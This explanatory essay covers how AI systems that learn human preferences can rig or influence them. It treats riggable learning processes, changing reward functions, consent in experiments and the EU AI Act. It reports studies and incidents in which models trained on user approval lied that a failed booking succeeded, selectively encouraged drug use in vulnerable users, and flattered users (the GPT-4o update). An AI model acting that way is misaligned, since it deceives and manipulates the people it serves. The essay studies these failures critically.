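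Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. This sum averages the reward functions themselves, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. If the agent can shift the average, the process is *riggable*.

| What the child believes | Learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | None, because both reveal the same fact |
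| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not its probabilities |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Determines the answer |

The child asks the same question in every row. If the parents agree, the right career was settled before the child asked, and either parent can reveal it. In the second row, the mother might be about to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's career would then depend on which parent the child asked, so nothing made either career the right one beforehand.

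The stricter definition therefore allows a question that reveals an existing fact about someone's preferences, but rules out one that helps to create that fact. A robot may ask how someone feels about the laptop on the table if they already care about it or already don't. If the question makes them start caring, the robot's learning process is influenceable. If the worker has no preference between soup and bread until someone asks, no question about that preference can meet the definition.

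Unriggable processes still leave some room for manipulation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally aims to win. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that makes it aim for its opponent to win. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent flips the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent flips the switch. Still, an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

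### Manipulation as regret

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose a definition of manipulation that applies to the person rather than the learning process. A system *overrides* someone's reward function R if its action a puts them in a situation where their own behaviour has high regret by R:

Reg(a, R) = max_b V_R(b) − V_R(a)

V_R(a) is the total reward, measured by R, from the person's behaviour after the system does a, and b ranges over everything the system could have done. The cake adverts override the worker's values if she then eats cake when fruit would have been much better by those values. An informative advert that leads her to a better lunch does not override them.

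Even a system that is fairly sure of someone's values may override them. Suppose the worker, left alone, would get 60 points from her lunches over 100 days. After the adverts, she would get everything she then wanted, worth 100 points by her new standard but only 58 by her old one. The system assigns a 5 percent probability to her new standard being the right one for someone who has seen the adverts. It expects 0.05 · 100 + 0.95 · 58 = 60.1 points from running them, so it runs them. At 1 percent, it would leave her alone. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the system also chooses which new values to instil, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy and sacrifice little by the old standard.

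Because the definition compares the system's action with the best one available, a system that could have made the worker perfectly rational, and didn't, counts as having overridden her values. Awkwardly, taking control away from an irrational person can then count as serving them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. The definition also needs R as an input, so under the sign-flipped decomposition, in which the worker always wanted cake, the same adverts count as correcting her mistake.

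### Whose values should count

If a person's values change, someone has to decide which values the system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models changing values by giving the person a state θ at each moment, where each state has its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions affect both the world and the next θ. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, a change in θ may reflect a corrected mistake rather than a new preference.

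In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first scores −100 by his current values, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If the system scores each step by the values Bob holds at that moment, converting him gives a positive total from the third step. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants most of all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one.

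Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose values count:

| Values that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The system converts Bob if it has enough time |
| The person's final values | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person's initial values | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and it pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
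| The values the person would have had without the system | The system still pushes Derek, and gets no credit for helping people improve their values |
| Values at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | Often the system can do nothing |
| Values at each moment, but the system looks only one step ahead | The system may still use quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set of values that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still lead the person away from it |
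| All the values the person could come to have | Often the system can do nothing |

Under the initial-values rule, a system can change a person's values even though it gains nothing from changing the standard by which it is judged. In Derek's case, the best way to satisfy his ambition is to make him a poet, which happens to destroy the ambition. The system would then keep him writing, however unhappy he was.

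The last rule lets the system influence people only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function they could come to have. It would allow tutoring that a student would approve of both before and after the lessons. For Bob, it allows only inaction, because the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them disagree about every other action.

Limiting how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon removes influence that takes time to work, such as converting Bob. But clickbait works immediately and loses people's trust later, so a system with a longer horizon would avoid it.

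Choosing between Bob's earlier and later values requires another normative assumption, even if an analyst knows every reward function and exactly how each one changes. Carroll and colleagues argue that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. For example, Bob might dread learning to swim and later be glad that someone made him. The numbers alone therefore can't justify siding with the Bob who has never seen a conspiracy theory, though that choice may seem obvious.

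### What happened when models learned from approval

A thumbs-up is behaviour, so it depends on the user's planner as well as their values. A system that learns to get more thumbs-ups may do so by serving people better, exploiting their mistakes or changing what they want.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that exploitation could be severe. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. It learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model being trained learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

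In another setting, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop this. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

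Williams and colleagues built these settings so that harmful behaviour would be rewarded, and another language model played the users. Most of the harmful behaviour exploited desires or ignorance the users already had. In the case closest to steering, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model being trained learned to play down the risks, because simulated users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards. The researchers call that setup unrealistic.

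A milder failure affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

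Before the release, the company had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users seemed to like it. The test had the same weakness as an experiment that measures only session length. It could show that people approved of the new version, but not whether it was good for them.

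Later evidence from real conversations is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs, lead them to judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received more approval than average.

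Some people who had sent messages written by the chatbot regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most people who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed still held those beliefs, so an observer who relied on regret would have missed these cases. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it during the same conversation. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen.

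### Where the flattery comes from

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism by which imperfect human feedback leads a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Before preference training, the models scored at least 92 percent as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

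People's preferences also favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable response more often, but only by 11, 9 and 2 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Two other sources of flattery were easier to see. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when an automated judge rewarded qualities such as supportiveness than when the judge was told to play them down. It rose by about 7 points when 14 models received a profile of the user just before the question.

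These results make it less likely that ordinary preference training is the main cause of flattery. We can learn less from them about the incentive to steer people, because Yang and colleagues studied models that learned mostly from data collected in advance. That incentive arises when a system's actions can affect the person whose later ratings determine its reward. None of these studies shows that a model changed someone's values to make that person easier to satisfy. Models can move people's opinions when researchers tell them to, but it is still unknown whether training on approval leads them to do so unprompted outside a simulation.

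### What the remedies cost

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell a system to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope an hour from now. The system can rig this by writing the goal. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the system on, changing what is in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

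The drawback is that the system can no longer treat everything people tell it as correct. In the grid experiment, one version of the agent treated only the mother's answer as correct, so it had to walk to her even though the father was closer, which lowered its expected score from 5.2 points to 5.0. That loss is small, but a system that serves the office worker for years would have to work out what she would have wanted without it, and the evidence would weaken the longer it served her. What she would have wanted is a question at Pearl's level of imagining. The canteen could keep a random group of customers away from the system and learn what they want on average, but not what she in particular would have wanted.

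People would also lose the ability to correct the system's goals as they go along. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle much in advance. An uninfluenceable process can still produce a system that changes people. Such a process removes the system's incentive to change what it learns, but a system that had learned Derek's ambition perfectly would still make him a poet.

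Another approach is to let the system influence people's values but give it no credit for the change. Carroll and colleagues' fourth rule does this by scoring each action as

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no system) · R_θ(s_t, a_t)

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at time t. Bob would have stayed as he was without the system, so every conspiracy theory costs 100 points and the system has no reason to convert him. But the rule also ignores what people learn. If the system tells the worker about the caffeine and she stops wanting cake, it must go on scoring cake by the preferences of someone who doesn't know.

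*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting both the total difference between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, and how quickly that difference can grow. In the earlier soup example, each of the worker's choices raised or lowered the soup's value to her by 0.01. A limit that kept this value within 0.01 of its starting point would have allowed the first five questions, whose effects partly cancelled out, but not the sixth, which raised the value to 0.02 above that point. The limit would have prevented the error in the final estimate but left a range four times as wide.

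Enforcing such a limit requires measuring the shift. When preferences can't be observed, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people do in a fixed situation. By that measure, a notice that corrects a false belief about caffeine may count as much toward the limit as an advert that changes someone's taste. A strict limit would therefore also prevent many of the interventions that reveal errors.

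Reducing a model's tendency to agree with users has a similar drawback. Users often tell a model things it should accept, including that its last answer was wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model can become less reliable if developers suppress users' influence without preserving its ability to learn from them. A person's objections are some of the best evidence a system has about what that person values.

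After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. Blocking the update in April 2025 would have been the right decision. But the policy also lets a few testers overrule what many more users seem to want, and the testers may sometimes be wrong about what is good for those users.

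## Consent, deception and the rules on experimenting with people

A canteen manager who wonders why the office worker buys cake could move the cake, relabel it or serve her decaf without telling her. A university researcher doing the same would normally need an ethics committee's approval first. The committee would expect participants to know what they were agreeing to, and the risks to be in proportion to what the researcher could learn. A researcher who withheld anything should tell participants afterwards, in a *debriefing*.

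These requirements conflict with identification because people who know the purpose of a test may respond differently. If the worker knows that someone is checking whether she gives in to cake, she may take fruit to look disciplined.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested how disclosure affects persuasion by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points when a prominent label said the content was AI-generated. The label added little, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. When participants could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, their support rose by only 6.3 points. An experimenter could therefore have disclosed the use of AI with almost no change in the result, but disclosing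 the chatbot's purpose halved the effect. Both the larger and the smaller figures are accurate, but the smaller one applies to people who are on their guard.

Many researchers compromise by asking for consent to a study without describing all of it. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) agreed to read and answer messages from an AI assistant about a fictional situation, and the consent form warned them that it left out some details. The researchers later revealed the assistant's hidden incentive and explained the whole design. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants learned about the chatbot's conversational strategies in stages during an interview and could then withdraw their data.

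Debriefing works best when researchers know what to correct. Costello and colleagues could correct the false claims their AI systems had made about conspiracy theories. They also found that participants whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more, than those it had argued out of one. Participants' satisfaction with a study therefore doesn't show that it did them no harm.

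### What a milder test gives up

The interventions in earlier sections impose very different burdens. This table runs from the mildest to the harshest:

| Intervention | What it imposes | What the test above it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An open question | A few minutes, and perhaps a new thought | – |
| True information, such as the caffeine notice | Possibly unwelcome news | What people choose once they know, as opposed to what they say they would choose |
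| A changed default | A different outcome for anyone who does nothing | Who goes along with whatever they are given |
| Withholding a payoff when someone picks an option | Losses they didn't expect | Whether they notice evidence against what they believe |
| A forced run of fabricated failures | More losses, with no way to avoid them | Milder biases, which people may not show if they are free to leave |

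Biechy and colleagues recommend low-stakes tests with consenting people, using counter-evidence they can check instead of fabricated outcomes. The canteen could, for example, measure the caffeine in last month's cups and show the worker the results. But the manager would then be limited to the number of failures that really occurred. The worker might also believe a printed measurement more readily than her own memory of feeling tired that afternoon, so her reaction wouldn't show whether she notices failures by herself.

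Even watching people can impose on them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper after complaints that it had distressed the online community they studied. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9 percent of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

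For one week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether emotions spread through its news feed. It didn't ask the users involved. *Informed consent in social media research* (Chiong, 2014) gives their number as 689,003. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, and hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

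Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. Detecting effects this small requires a huge number of people. The effects are also on word use, and people may match the tone of the posts around them without feeling any different.

When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014, they wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy (quoted in Science-Based Medicine). Facebook didn't add research to the uses listed in that policy until months after the experiment. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* says the outcry that followed arose mainly because users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms and nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The journal's editor-in-chief,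 Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent".

Three months earlier, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) had used a milder method that relied on rain instead of an experimenter's intervention. Rain made people's posts gloomier, and it also affected the posts of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. For each person the rain affected directly, it changed the emotional tone of one or two others. This method didn't require hiding any posts, but it assumes that rain in one city affects friends elsewhere only through what people in the rainy city express. It also can't show how Facebook's own filter affects its users.

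Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, only observed people. They compared the tweets people had seen with the tweets they later wrote, using a statistical baseline in place of a control group. This imposes even less on people, but the answer depends on how well the baseline accounts for everything else that makes people who read gloomy tweets write gloomy tweets themselves.

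### Undisclosed AI commenters on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post opinions for others to argue against and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that paid participants in ordinary persuasion studies know someone is observing them, which may affect how they respond.

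The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of AI. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second AI had guessed from their past messages. The third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before posting.

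| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a personal profile | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The draft describes the AI replies as three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But the researchers randomised only the kind of AI, so the comparison with humans is observational. They also dropped 583 posts, more than half, because someone later deleted them. If posters who disliked a reply were more likely to delete the discussion, the rates are too high. The comparison between the first two rows is more reliable, and it suggests that profiling people without their knowledge gained the researchers almost nothing.

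In some replies, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). It is often reasonable to change your mind after hearing from someone with first-hand experience. A reader who awarded a delta to such a reply may have reasoned well from false evidence, so the experiment can't show whether people were easy to manipulate or just reasonably trusting.

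The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance justified doing so. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and made the experiment public in April. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that one moderator distinguished between studying the forum's data, which the moderators often help researchers do, and manipulating its members. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum might stop working if its members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

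The case also shows how weak ethical review can be. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee. The instructions for the profiling AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

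The university at first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* says Reddit had itself caught and removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

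Researchers have since learned a lot about AI persuasion from people who agreed to take part. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) drew on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and, unlike the Zurich study, included human persuaders in the experiment itself. But such studies don't test persuasion in an ordinary setting. Kalla and two co-authors found that their covertly persuasive chatbot hardly moved opinions in everyday use, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. The Zurich researchers were right that the setting matters, though the forum they used, where people ask for counter-arguments, isn't very typical either.

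### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

Facebook already filtered the posts people saw, and nobody had consented to that either. Defenders of the experiment, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, argued that it is inconsistent to let a company impose an untested policy on everyone but condemn it for comparing two versions.

Meyer and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants staff to follow safety precautions can print the precautions on their badges or on a poster. People tended to accept either policy for all patients, but more objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives. Perhaps they assumed that a competent director would already know which policy was better.

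The canteen manager is in the same position. It would be odd if she needed permission to toss a coin each morning to decide whether the fruit goes first, but not to put it first for everyone because it seems like a good idea. Tossing a coin affects fewer people and lets her learn something about whether the change helps, which she would never find out by putting the fruit first every day.

Other evidence suggests that people object more to the policies being tested than to the experiment itself. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it. This fits the Reddit case better, because few people would accept having software pose as a rape victim, even outside an experiment. Meyer and colleagues' argument is strongest when the organisation could openly adopt every option it tests. Facebook's case is harder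 to classify, because a filter that hides sad posts might be a defensible product, but it is hard to see who would benefit from one that hides happy posts.

### Where the law applies

The main US federal regulation on research with people, the *Common Rule*, mostly binds institutions that receive federal funding. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. KevinMD (2014) points out that a company's tests of its own product usually fall outside this definition. Google, for example, once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that attracted the most clicks. There would have been no controversy if Facebook had not published its results, so companies have a reason not to publish what they learn about manipulating people.

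The Common Rule allows ethics boards to waive consent when research would be impracticable without the waiver, but the risk must also be minimal. Participants should receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

The European Union regulates the technique instead. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

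A company can break this rule without intending to manipulate anyone, because a manipulative effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback, but they exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban. The requirement of significant harm also narrows the ban considerably. A canteen system that makes the office worker prefer cake, because cake never sells out, would probably not do enough harm to be banned. Neither would most of the Reddit replies, since reconsidering how much teachers should earn does little harm.

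A second rule, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This would have mattered on Reddit, where the researchers say no user voiced a suspicion that AI was involved. But where people already know, it requires only the kind of label that made no difference in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. That paper suggests borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose their audience.

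The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for science, as well as testing before a product reaches the market. The second exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, so an experiment on a product's existing users is subject to the Act. But the Act's ban concerns manipulation and harm, and doesn't give those users a general right to refuse to take part.

### Nudging and autonomy

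A changed default is one of the milder interventions in the table, but critics object to it even when it helps people, because someone who enrols in a pension through a pre-ticked form hasn't weighed up the pension. The usual defence is that people can still opt out and that the nudge leads them to what they wanted anyway. The second claim requires knowing what they wanted, which experiments with defaults only partly reveal.

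Hausman offers a defence that doesn't depend on hidden preferences. He distinguishes two kinds of apparent mistake. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Given her own preferences, she would not have drunk it had she known. Hausman's friend Mary, who is close to diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. She knew all the facts, so calling her choice a mistake means deciding which of her preferences counts.

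Hausman would have policymakers leave that question alone and rely on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, such as saving for retirement and eating healthily. A cafeteria can display healthier food more prominently without knowing whether this benefits any particular customer, since it will help many and do little harm to the rest. Policymakers can therefore nudge people without identifying their values. The drawback is that the standard for what is good for a person no longer comes from that person, and people with unusual aims have to notice the nudge before they can resist it.

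Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, raise a different worry. A *boost* trains people to overcome a bias, whereas many nudges use the bias and leave it in place. In their model, boosting costs nothing and lasts forever, yet a policymaker may avoid it. Suppose a government and its citizens both want more saving this year, and a boost is worth 10 to each of them and a nudge only 8. Next year there is an even chance that the government will want something the citizens don't, and a nudge would then be worth 6 to it. By nudging now, the government loses 2 this year but keeps the bias in place, which is worth 3 to it on average next year, so it nudges. Voters could remove such a government, but they may not notice what it is doing.

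Whoever runs the experiments has the same incentive. Someone who knows which customers accept whatever default they are given can help or exploit them. Telling those customers what the experiment revealed would reduce the risk of exploitation, but it would also make them less predictable next time.

### When a sound belief counts as a bias

A test for bias can also misclassify people. Suppose that 5 percent of a system's 1,000 users are biased and that the test classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It will flag 45 of the 50 biased users and 95 of the 950 others, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are unbiased. If the test withholds 16 payoffs from each user, it will withhold more than 15,000 from unbiased users in order to identify 45 biased ones.

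Flagged users may find it hard to show that they are not biased. If the system classifies the worker's trust in her coffee machine as confirmation bias, any defence she makes of the machine will look like a symptom of that bias. The system might then steer her to a worse machine and discount her complaints about it. Biechy and colleagues accept that a user who seems biased may simply be right, and they call for benchmarks against known facts, which the canteen can provide by measuring the caffeine.

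No measurement would settle whether Mary should have eaten the mousse. Hausman allows that she may be a lover of good food who hasn't yet shaken off a strict upbringing, in which case it is her regret that we should distrust. Even Gertrude's case is less certain than it looks, because she may have known about the poison and drunk it to protect her son.

A system that treats every choice as a considered preference also does harm, because it will keep serving the app to someone who wishes they were asleep. But that person can still complain and be believed. When the diagnosis is uncertain, it is safer to offer help that people can decline, like the time limits in the social media experiment, which participants set for themselves and could leave off if they didn't have a problem.
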